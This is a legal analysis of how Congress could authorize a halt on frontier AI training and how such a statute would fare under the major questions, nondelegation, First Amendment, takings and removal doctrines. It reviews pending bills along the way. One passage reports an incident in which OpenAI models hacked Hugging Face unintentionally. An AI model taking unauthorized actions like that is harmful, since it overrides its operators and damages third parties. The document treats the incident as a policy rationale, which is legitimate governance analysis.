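The Atomic Energy Act bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing a reactor it considers harmful to public safety. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit threw out the commission's findings about long-term storage of used fuel. The commission then stopped issuing final licenses that depended on those findings, and resumed in 2014.

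The licensing pause is a useful example for an AI agency because one unsolved problem held up approvals across an industry, and the commission needed no new law to justify waiting. But existing reactors kept running, staff kept reviewing applications, and the commission planned to finish the missing study within about two years. An AI agency could not say when anyone would be able to prove that the risk was as low as one in a million.

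Congress gave clearer instructions about missing evidence when it amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. Before then, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA if the agency did nothing. Now the company has to wait for the EPA to make a finding about the chemical's risk, and the EPA must leave cost out of that finding. If the information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation", the EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk.

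Drafters could copy most of that provision for AI, but developers would use the words "or limits" to argue that the agency had to consider letting them train under containment before it refused outright. An act meant to stop training should therefore require the agency to refuse.

Congress has also written laws that rule out a ban. The 2009 tobacco act lets the FDA set standards for tobacco products, including their nicotine content. But it prohibits the agency from banning all cigarettes or requiring nicotine yields of zero, "because of the importance of a decision" to do so.

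An AI agency with a general power to set standards might cite this in its favor. Congress apparently thought a power over standards could extend to a ban, or it would not have ruled one out, so an AI act with no such exception arguably allows a halt. Developers would answer that Congress was being careful after the long fight over tobacco, and that silence is not clear authorization. The developers have the better argument under the major questions doctrine.

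Opponents of a halt could ask Congress for a similar exception, but they would need to word it carefully. In January 2025 the FDA proposed to cut nicotine in cigarettes to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, far below the usual level but not zero. If an AI act said only that the agency may not "ban" frontier training, the agency could argue that the example rule complies, because any developer that makes the required showing would be approved. A better exception would also cover standards that no developer can meet.

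### Why the power to "prohibit" did not include tariffs

"Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In the tariff case, the government argued that a president who can block imports can also take the milder step of taxing them. It placed "regulate" on a scale from "compel" to "prohibit", with tariffs in between.

The Supreme Court majority answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers in the act. The nine verbs let a president control transactions, whereas a tariff raises money. The government had conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission's power to "regulate" the trading of securities does not let it tax that trading. The majority also noted that the act covers exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so part of the act would be unconstitutional if "regulate" included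 taxes.

Under this reasoning, an AI agency with the power to prohibit training runs could probably allow them on conditions, such as containment or outside monitors, because conditions are a weaker form of the same control. It could not tax developers for each operation. If Congress wanted to discourage large runs by making them more expensive, it would have to say so in the statute.

The majority also read "regulate" in light of the verbs around it. Suppose an AI act let an agency "evaluate, monitor, inspect and regulate" frontier training. Developers can keep training while officials evaluate, monitor and inspect them, so a judge would probably read "regulate" as allowing training to continue too. Adding "prohibit" to the list would help, but only if the statute applied that verb to training. A power to prohibit the "deployment" of dangerous models would not be enough.

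Very broad wording has occasionally been enough. In 1976, the Court let the president charge license fees on imported oil under a law that allowed him to take "such action" as he "deems necessary" to adjust imports. The majority in the tariff case distinguished that law partly because it contained this broad language, which the emergency act lacks, and partly because it already mentioned duties. An AI agency could make a similar argument if its act directed it to take whatever action it judged necessary and elsewhere mentioned refusals or suspensions of training.

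When a statute limits the power it grants, a judge can more easily believe that Congress thought about that power and decided how far it should go. One of the tariff laws that Roberts cited, for example, caps the tariff rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days.

### Clauses for the example rule

The weakest version is the one that Congress is most likely to pass:

> The Agency shall set standards necessary for the safety of artificial intelligence.

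This would probably not support the example rule, because neither "standards" nor "safety" shows that Congress considered stopping the activity. A better clause would name the activity:

> The Agency shall set standards for the safety of training runs above 10^27 operations.

Developers could no longer say that Congress was thinking only of products on the market. The act should also count every stage of a model's training together, or a developer could split a run into two halves that each fall below the limit. But a standard for the safety of training runs still suggests that some runs will take place. The agency's position would improve much more if Congress forbade the activity and put the burden of proof on the developer:

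> No person may begin a training run above 10^27 operations without the Agency's approval. The Agency shall refuse approval unless the applicant shows that the run is safe.

The example rule would probably survive under this approval statute. Congress would have made refusal the default, so the agency would avoid OSHA's mistake with benzene. "Shall refuse" is stronger than "may refuse" because it gives the agency no choice when an applicant's evidence falls short.

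The word "safe" would still leave the statute open to challenge. Developers would quote the statement in the benzene opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and argue that the agency had chosen an impossible risk limit on its own. Congress could remove that argument by writing the limit into the act, requiring applicants to show a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in a million. It would also have to define a catastrophe, for example by a number of deaths.

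Developers could still argue that Congress would not have created an approval office, with staff and deadlines, if it expected the office to reject everyone. The next sentence deals with that:

> The Agency shall refuse approval even if no applicant can make this showing and all such training in the United States stops as a result.

This sentence would do more than any other in the act to help the rule survive the major questions doctrine. It would probably satisfy both Gorsuch and Barrett, and Kavanaugh would find it very hard to say that Congress had not considered a halt.

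Congress could then deal with cost:

> Congress finds that the danger justifies the cost of stopping such training, including lost investment and delayed scientific and medical advances. The Agency shall not consider cost in deciding an application.

The finding shows that Congress made the tradeoff itself. The instruction to the agency protects its refusals from a challenge like the one in *Michigan v. EPA*, which the EPA lost because it ignored cost. Drafters could support the finding with companies' statements. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Quoting such promises in the act would make it harder to claim that Congress never imagined a halt.

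A time limit is useful, though the agency does not strictly need one:

> This section expires five years after enactment.

A five-year sunset clause answers Gorsuch's worry that a president could veto a repeal, since the agency's power would expire unless Congress renewed it. The danger for supporters of a halt is that if Congress were deadlocked in the fifth year, training could resume even if no one had learned to make it safe.

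The last clause prepares for defeat in court:

> If a court holds that the Agency may not refuse approval under this section, no person may begin a training run above 10^27 operations except under the containment requirements of section 5.

An ordinary severability clause keeps the rest of an act in force when a court strikes down one part. It would help little here, because without the approval requirement the act might no longer restrict training. A fallback provision replaces the part that was struck down. Congress included one in a 1985 deficit-reduction law in case courts rejected the Comptroller General's role in spending cuts. The Supreme Court rejected that role a year later in *Bowsher v. Synar*, and the fallback procedure took effect.

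### The bills in Congress

Each of the following bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

| Bill | What it would restrict | Who would impose the restriction | Support for the example rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Congress, then a new department | Not needed during the pause; doubtful afterwards |
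| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Deployment without disclosure to the government | Congress | None |
| Homeland Security shutdown bill (July 2026) | AI systems judged capable of catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security | Weak |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (March 2026) | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Congress | None |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

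Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

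The threshold is a hundred times lower than the example rule's. At the same prices, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, so the pause would affect many companies that are far from the frontier. But because Congress would be imposing the pause, the major questions doctrine would give those companies little help.

The end of the pause is less clear. The department could shorten the pause by publishing weak rules quickly, or prolong it by hiring staff slowly. Companies could ask a court to order the department to finish its rules, but judges seldom tell an agency how fast to hire. A fixed end date in the statute would avoid this problem.

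The example rule would have weaker support once the pause ended. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department's rules would make companies submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A requirement to submit a plan is not a requirement to get permission to train. Stan adds that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The charter requirement is probably the best basis for a halt, but developers would say that it lets the department choose which companies may build advanced AI, not stop all of them from building it.

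The permanent ban depends heavily on definitions. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, the ban includes systems that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

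*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that these words already cover leading models. It points out that the sponsors themselves said, when they introduced the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but its reading of the text is fair. The bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy any system these words cover.

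If the department enforced the ban that way, it would remove existing products from the market as well as stop new training. Developers would argue that Congress would not shut down a huge industry through the phrase "could lead to". The sponsors' announcement would be weak evidence against them, because it shows what two members thought, not what Congress enacted. Judges also tend to read criminal laws narrowly, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The ban's reach would be much clearer if the statute listed the kinds of current system it covers.

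Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with AI that builds better AI, and he thinks it might attract Republicans. That bill would need to define "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that, according to Reason, the current bill uses once and doesn't define.

### The other three bills

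Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, praises the bill for making developers disclose essentially everything about their most advanced systems to a government evaluation program before deployment. But the bill would let developers train those systems first.

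A judge could also reasonably read the bill as reserving the decision about a halt for Congress. According to the text on congress.wiki, officials would develop "proposed options" for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a detailed recommendation within 360 days. The Department of Energy would struggle to argue that Congress had already authorized a policy that the bill only asks it to recommend.

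The bill's definition of covered systems is worth copying. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary may propose another definition that takes effect only if Congress approves it. The agency could therefore respond to new technology without extending its own power.

The July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems "deemed capable of causing 'catastrophic harm'", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors, from both parties, cited a recent incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. The bill would explicitly grant power over dangerous systems, so a developer would struggle to challenge a shutdown order under the major questions doctrine.

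But officials can only shut down something that exists. The department might reasonably apply its shutdown power to a training run in progress if the partly trained model were already dangerous. The example rule, however, applies before a run starts and covers every developer, whether or not anyone has found its model dangerous. To support that rule, the bill would need to let the department prohibit training as well as order shutdowns.

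The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), another Sanders bill, says that building or upgrading AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" until Congress passes further laws and expressly ends the moratorium. Congress itself would impose the ban, and no agency could lift it. But developers could keep using their existing data centers, so training would slow over time rather than stop.

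Those further laws would have to provide for government approval of AI products, share the economic gains with workers and prevent higher electricity bills, among other things. These conditions have little legal force, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. They are better understood as what the sponsor wants in return for ending it.

The definitions show how hard it is to target the right activity. A site counts if developers use it to build or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling, even if nobody uses it for AI, so a large supercomputer for climate research could qualify.

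The bill's ban is strong by the standard of the model clauses, but almost everything else in it is weak. It has no end date, no fallback and no stated penalty, although the Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Its findings are mostly statements by prominent people, such as Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. None states that Congress has weighed the drawbacks of a moratorium and accepted them.

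Developers could even quote some of the bill's findings to argue against stopping only in the United States. Two findings record that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic would support a slowdown if other countries joined in. The bill partly addresses this argument by banning exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws.

### Whether Congress can foresee enough

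Kagan's objection to the major questions doctrine is especially strong for AI because legislators cannot predict which abilities will be dangerous in five years or what tests will exist. A law full of exact definitions may therefore soon be useless.

The threshold is a good example. Suppose better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third as many operations each year. A model that takes 10^27 operations today would take

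10^27 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^24

five years from now. A moratorium fixed at 10^27 would by then allow models as capable as the ones it originally stopped, trained with less than half a percent of the computation.

This is a good reason to let an agency lower the threshold, perhaps no further than a minimum that Congress sets, or with Congress's approval as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but not to leave out the power to halt training. Legislators do not need to know how future models will work to decide what should happen if nobody can show that those models are safe. They can authorize a halt in one sentence and leave the technical details to the agency.

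That sentence would be harder to pass, because some members of Congress who would vote for "standards necessary for safety" would not vote to accept the end of all frontier training. Supporters of the doctrine would reply that if most members won't vote for the sentence, Congress has not decided to allow a halt. That reply is strong in ordinary times, but less reassuring if the danger develops faster than Congress can act.

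Congress has acted fairly quickly on a new technology before. In April 2015, Chinese researchers reported editing the genes of human embryos. That December, Congress added a short provision to a spending law that stopped the FDA from considering applications to test treatments made from embryos with heritable genetic changes, and it has renewed the provision repeatedly. The provision works because the drug law already required the FDA's permission for such tests, so Congress only had to stop the agency from giving it. Developers don't need federal permission to train an AI model, so Congress would have to prohibit training directly.

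## Constitutional limits that remain under an explicit statute

A statute that clearly authorizes a halt would satisfy the major questions doctrine, but developers could still argue that the statute is unconstitutional. They would claim that Congress had delegated too much lawmaking power, that training a model is a form of speech, and that the government must pay for data centers it leaves idle. A carefully written statute would probably survive all three claims. A greater concern for supporters of a halt is a June 2026 ruling on the president's power to fire agency heads, under which a president could largely decide when a halt starts and stops.

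### How much guidance Congress must give

The nondelegation doctrine comes from the opening of Article I of the Constitution, which gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress. Congress may leave some choices to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide those choices, a test the Supreme Court adopted in a 1928 tariff case. The Court has struck down a statute on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

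The latest challenge to fail concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay for it, and the statute sets no rate or cap. For early 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the payment at 25.2 percent of the revenue it counts for this purpose. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Roberts, Kavanaugh, Barrett and the other two liberal justices.

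Kagan asked whether Congress had made clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its power ends. The statute says that payments must be "sufficient" to support the subsidies. She read that word as both a floor and a ceiling, so the FCC must collect as much as the program needs but no more. The ceiling limited the FCC because Congress had also said whom the program serves and had restricted it to services that are essential, affordable and already common in people's homes.

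She rejected the argument that Congress has to set a numerical limit. She pointed out that a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would meet that requirement but hardly constrain the agency.

Developers could cite a passage in which Kagan repeated an earlier statement that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will "affect the entire national economy" than when it settles a narrow technical point, such as what counts as a country grain elevator. They would argue that a halt to frontier training is among the actions that require the most guidance. An agency with an explicit statute would struggle to deny this, since Congress would have passed the statute because the stakes were so high.

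### When the only standard is "safe"

Suppose Congress bans large training runs unless an agency approves them as "safe", and gives the agency no further guidance. The agency would rely on *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, a 2001 air-quality case in which the Supreme Court held that "requisite to protect the public health" was enough guidance for setting standards that affect the whole economy. The Court said it had never required Congress to specify how much of a harm is too much. Under that precedent, the approval statute would probably be upheld.

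The greater danger is that judges would save the statute by narrowing it, as Justice Stevens did in the benzene case. *The New Nondelegation*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, explains that he read "safe" to require a significant risk partly because OSHA's broader reading might have made the statute unconstitutional. The essay concedes that his reading was arguably not the most natural one. A court could similarly uphold an AI statute but require the agency to approve some training runs that fall short of the one-in-a-million standard, which might end the halt.

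More detail would prevent this. Congress could define a catastrophe and write the one-in-a-million limit into the act, as the model clauses do. But those clauses only tell the agency when to refuse. They don't say when it must approve, so they set a floor without a ceiling. One more sentence would supply it:

> The Agency shall approve a training run if the applicant makes this showing.

Supporters of a halt would lose nothing from that for now, because nobody can make the showing. It would also let a judge tell whether the agency had broken the law by refusing approval. The act should list the kinds of evidence that count, such as containment tests or estimates by a panel of independent experts. Otherwise the agency could avoid its duty to approve by always finding the evidence insufficient.

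Congress should also be careful about giving private organizations a role in regulation. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. In *Consumers' Research* it allowed the FCC to use a private company's financial projections, because the FCC appoints the company's board and makes the final decision. An AI agency could likewise take advice from private testing organizations, but the act should not make their conclusions binding, and especially not those of a committee of leading developers.

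A moratorium statute raises fewer of these problems, because an official would decide only whether the condition for ending it had been met. In 1892, the Court upheld a similar arrangement in a tariff law that let the president suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries he found to be treating American products unfairly.

### Gorsuch's stricter test

Gorsuch dissented in *Consumers' Research*, joined by Thomas and Alito. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he thought the statute gave away Congress's taxing power because it set neither a tax rate nor a meaningful cap.

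Gorsuch had explained his approach in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), a case about sex offender registration. He wrote that Congress must make the policy decisions but may let officials fill in details or find the facts on which a rule depends. A bare instruction to approve "safe" training would probably fail that test, because deciding how much risk the country should accept is a policy decision. If Congress itself set a risk limit of one in a million, the statute would be much more likely to pass, because the agency would only have to find whether a developer had met the limit. Gorsuch might still doubt that an estimate of something that has never happened is a finding of fact.

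Roberts joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, and Alito said he was willing to reconsider the nondelegation doctrine. That led commentators to expect a revival, but Roberts voted with Kagan in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Harvard Law Review's 2025 comment of the same name begins, "It's been another bad year for nondelegation." Developers would start with three likely votes and need two more from justices who recently declined to tighten the test. A drafter would still lose little by writing for Gorsuch, since the details that would satisfy him also help under Kagan's test.

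### Whether training a model is speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", so it applies to a moratorium enacted by statute as well as to an agency's rule. A court decides whether the law restricts speech and, if it does, how strong a justification the government needs.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with one another. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody uses to express ideas to other people. They think it probably does protect the text a model produces, as the user's speech.

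The argument about weights relies on the claim that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*, a 1999 case in which a mathematician wanted to publish encryption software. The court expressed no opinion on object code, and it later withdrew the decision. Researchers also examine weights to learn how models work, so weights have at least some use in scientific discussion.

The Third Circuit's ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) gives the government firmer support. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who aren't licensed manufacturers. A three-judge panel unanimously rejected the company's claim that all computer code is speech, holding that the First Amendment doesn't cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". The challenger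 has to show that people use the particular code to communicate ideas, and the company had not done so.

The judges drew on a distinction from a 2001 case about software for unlocking DVDs. Under that distinction, code may be speech when it communicates with another programmer, but never when it instructs a computer. A training run looks like instructions to a computer, because the developer is instructing tens of thousands of chips and no person reads the instructions as the run proceeds.

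The law is not settled. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Third Circuit had created a split among the appeals courts. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. The Third Circuit rejected that comparison because a score has no purely functional use.

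### The case for protecting training

Developers can argue that training a model is itself a form of expression, which is a better argument than "code is speech". *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) compares the training of Anthropic's Claude with *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's wedding websites as "pure speech". Anthropic's employees write a constitution, which sets out the values they want the model to have, and then train the model on it. On this view, the company is deciding what the model will say, as an editor does with a newspaper.

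*The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a broader version from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball wants lawyers to look for cases showing that the "creation, distribution, and *use*" of frontier AI is protected expression. He stresses that the technology is a language model, but expects national security to make such cases hard to win.

Developers could also cite a 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers and other publications, even though the tax had nothing to do with what they printed. They would argue that the government likewise can't single out the computation that produces a language model.

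The agency would rely on a 1986 case in which New York closed an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The Court saw no First Amendment problem, since the state was acting against the prostitution and would have closed any other business for the same reason. The example rule falls between that case and the ink tax case. It looks more like the ink tax because it applies only to AI. But like the bookstore closure, it targets a danger other than speech, namely what a model might do, and it would stop training on protein sequences as readily as training on novels.

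Özden's argument also works better against an order to change a model's values than against a halt, because such an order would resemble the forced expression at issue in *303 Creative*. Under a halt, Anthropic could still decide what its constitution says, publish it, and train smaller models on it.

### Stopping a computation and stopping a publication

Unlike a law against publishing, which keeps an existing message from people who want to receive it, the example rule forbids developers to carry out a calculation above a certain size. They may still publish their research and code, argue against the rule, and sell the models they already have. The Third Circuit borrowed a comparison from the law professor Orin Kerr that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to do it, but that doesn't make the robbery speech.

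The speech objection therefore grows stronger as a law moves from training toward publication:

| What the law restricts | Developers' best argument | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Running a large training computation | They are shaping what the model will say | Not speech, or moderate review |
| Releasing weights | Researchers share and study them | Unsettled |
| Publishing research or training methods | People read and discuss them | Very strong protection |
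| What users may generate with a model | It is the users' own speech | Strict review if the law targets content |

Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) sees only a "narrow path" to federal regulation of models whose weights anyone can download. Mark and Scher warn that courts would presume a law requiring research secrecy unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A drafter who wants both a training halt and research secrecy should put them in separate sections so that a court can strike down one and keep the other.

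Scholars disagree about the last row. Peter Salib argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech because no protected speaker communicates through them, though he accepts that rules on tools for speaking and listening get lighter review. The disagreement matters little to the example rule because users would keep the models they have.

A milder law that requires AI companies to disclose information could face a stronger speech objection than a halt on training, because it compels companies to speak and a halt does not. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state disclosure laws of this kind may violate the First Amendment.

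### How strong a justification the government would need

If a court decided that the example rule did restrict speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for laws that restrict speech regardless of its content. The government would have to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

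In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok to close in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They upheld the law because Congress was worried about China's access to the data of 170 million users, and they deferred to Congress's predictions about a danger that had not yet fully appeared. A court that showed the same deference on AI would probably uphold a halt backed by serious congressional findings.

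Under strict scrutiny, the government would need a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but developers would propose training under containment as a less restrictive alternative. The government would have to show why containment wasn't good enough, and it might lose.

The act's findings could determine which First Amendment test applies. If Congress complained that advanced models spread propaganda or persuade people of falsehoods, developers would argue that the act targets speech. The findings should instead deal with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. *Lawfare's AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the speech objections to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, "quite weak", although its authors disagreed about the bill's merits.

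If training counted as speech, an approval statute would have a weakness that a moratorium lacks, because requiring permission to speak is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept AI approval as an administrative prior restraint, given its procedural protections. But in a 1965 film censorship case, the Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. The example rule sets no deadline and makes the developer prove its case. Placing the burden of proof on the developer, which makes an approval statute so useful against the major questions doctrine, would therefore be its main defect as a restriction on speech.

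The agency could probably avoid the film rules by relying on a 2002 case about permits for large events in Chicago's parks. The Court held that a content-neutral permit system needs only clear standards that judges can enforce. A statute with a numerical limit, a list of acceptable evidence and a deadline for decisions would meet that test much more easily than one that required only that training be "safe".

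### Idle data centers

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If officials seized a company's chips or model weights, the government would almost certainly have to pay for them. Companies whose data centers lost value because of a halt would have a much weaker claim, since a law that restricts how owners use property is usually not a taking.

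Courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. A data center built for training can also run existing models, train smaller ones or sell ordinary cloud computing, so it would keep much of its value. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer received no compensation when the state banned alcohol, although the ban cut his brewery's value from about $10,000 to $2,500.

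An even closer case began in 1942, when the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to work the war effort needed. The owners sued for compensation and lost in the Supreme Court in 1958 because the government had not occupied or used the mines. A temporary halt is not automatically a taking either, as the Court held in 2002 about a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe.

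The owner of a facility useful only for very large training runs would have a stronger takings claim, especially if they had started building before anyone in Congress proposed a halt. But the usual remedy for a taking is money, which would leave training illegal.

### Due process

Mark and Scher consider due-process objections to approval regulation negligible. They discuss these objections under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but the Fifth Amendment places similar limits on the federal government. Courts uphold an economic regulation if it has any rational basis, and a fear of catastrophe would provide one.

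Developers have a right to fair procedure only if they already hold something the law protects, such as a license. Mark and Scher therefore advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company halfway through a $1 billion training run when the act takes effect has a stronger case than one applying for its first approval, which holds little that the law protects. The act should therefore specify whether runs already underway may finish and, if they may not, give their owners a hearing.

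Criminal penalties would also require fair warning. The Third Circuit rejected a claim that New Jersey's law on files for 3D-printing guns was too vague, because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a factual question. Whether a training run exceeded 10^27 operations is also a factual question, so Congress should attach the penalties to starting a run without approval rather than to training an "unsafe" model.

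### The president's control over a halt

Congress has often tried to keep sensitive decisions away from the president by giving them to a commission whose members he could fire only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the Constitution does not allow this for the FTC, and they overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had permitted it. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", and that the president must be able to remove the people who exercise that power.

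An agency that approved or refused training runs would fit that description. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

A statute that lets an agency halt training therefore gives much of that power to the president, who could replace commissioners until a majority refused every application, or appoint people willing to accept weak evidence so that training could resume. If Congress tried to protect the commissioners from being fired anyway, the courts would probably strike down the protection and leave the commission's powers intact, as they have in earlier cases. The president would then control the commission's powers, which Congress had meant to prevent.

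A sunset clause would end the agency's power without the president's signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests other ways to limit a president's influence, including narrower powers, quorum requirements, and a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. Each would work differently under an approval statute, where training is illegal until the commission acts. If approval required four of five votes, a president who wanted training to resume would struggle to get them. But a president who wanted a halt could leave seats empty, and so could a Senate that refused to confirm anyone. The act should also define the supermajority as a share of all seats, including vacant ones. Otherwise a president could fire the minority-party members, as Trump did at the FTC, and get a supermajority of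 those who remained.

The surest protection is to leave the agency less to decide. If Congress writes the risk limit, the acceptable evidence and the end date into the act, a president who wants a different result has to defend departing from the text in court. A developer could sue over a wrongful refusal, but a wrongful approval is harder to challenge because someone who merely fears a catastrophe may not have the concrete injury that federal courts require.

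A fallback clause could address *Slaughter* by providing that, if the president may remove commissioners at will, the commission loses its power to approve runs and a moratorium applies until Congress passes another law. Congress can't let one of its chambers lift the moratorium alone, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let a single house overrule the executive branch. Lifting the moratorium would take an ordinary statute, which the president could veto.

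Even a moratorium passed by Congress depends on the president to enforce it. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and the app stayed available for months without the sale Congress had required. To guard against this, Congress could let state attorneys general sue developers who break the moratorium, as some federal consumer laws already do for other violations.
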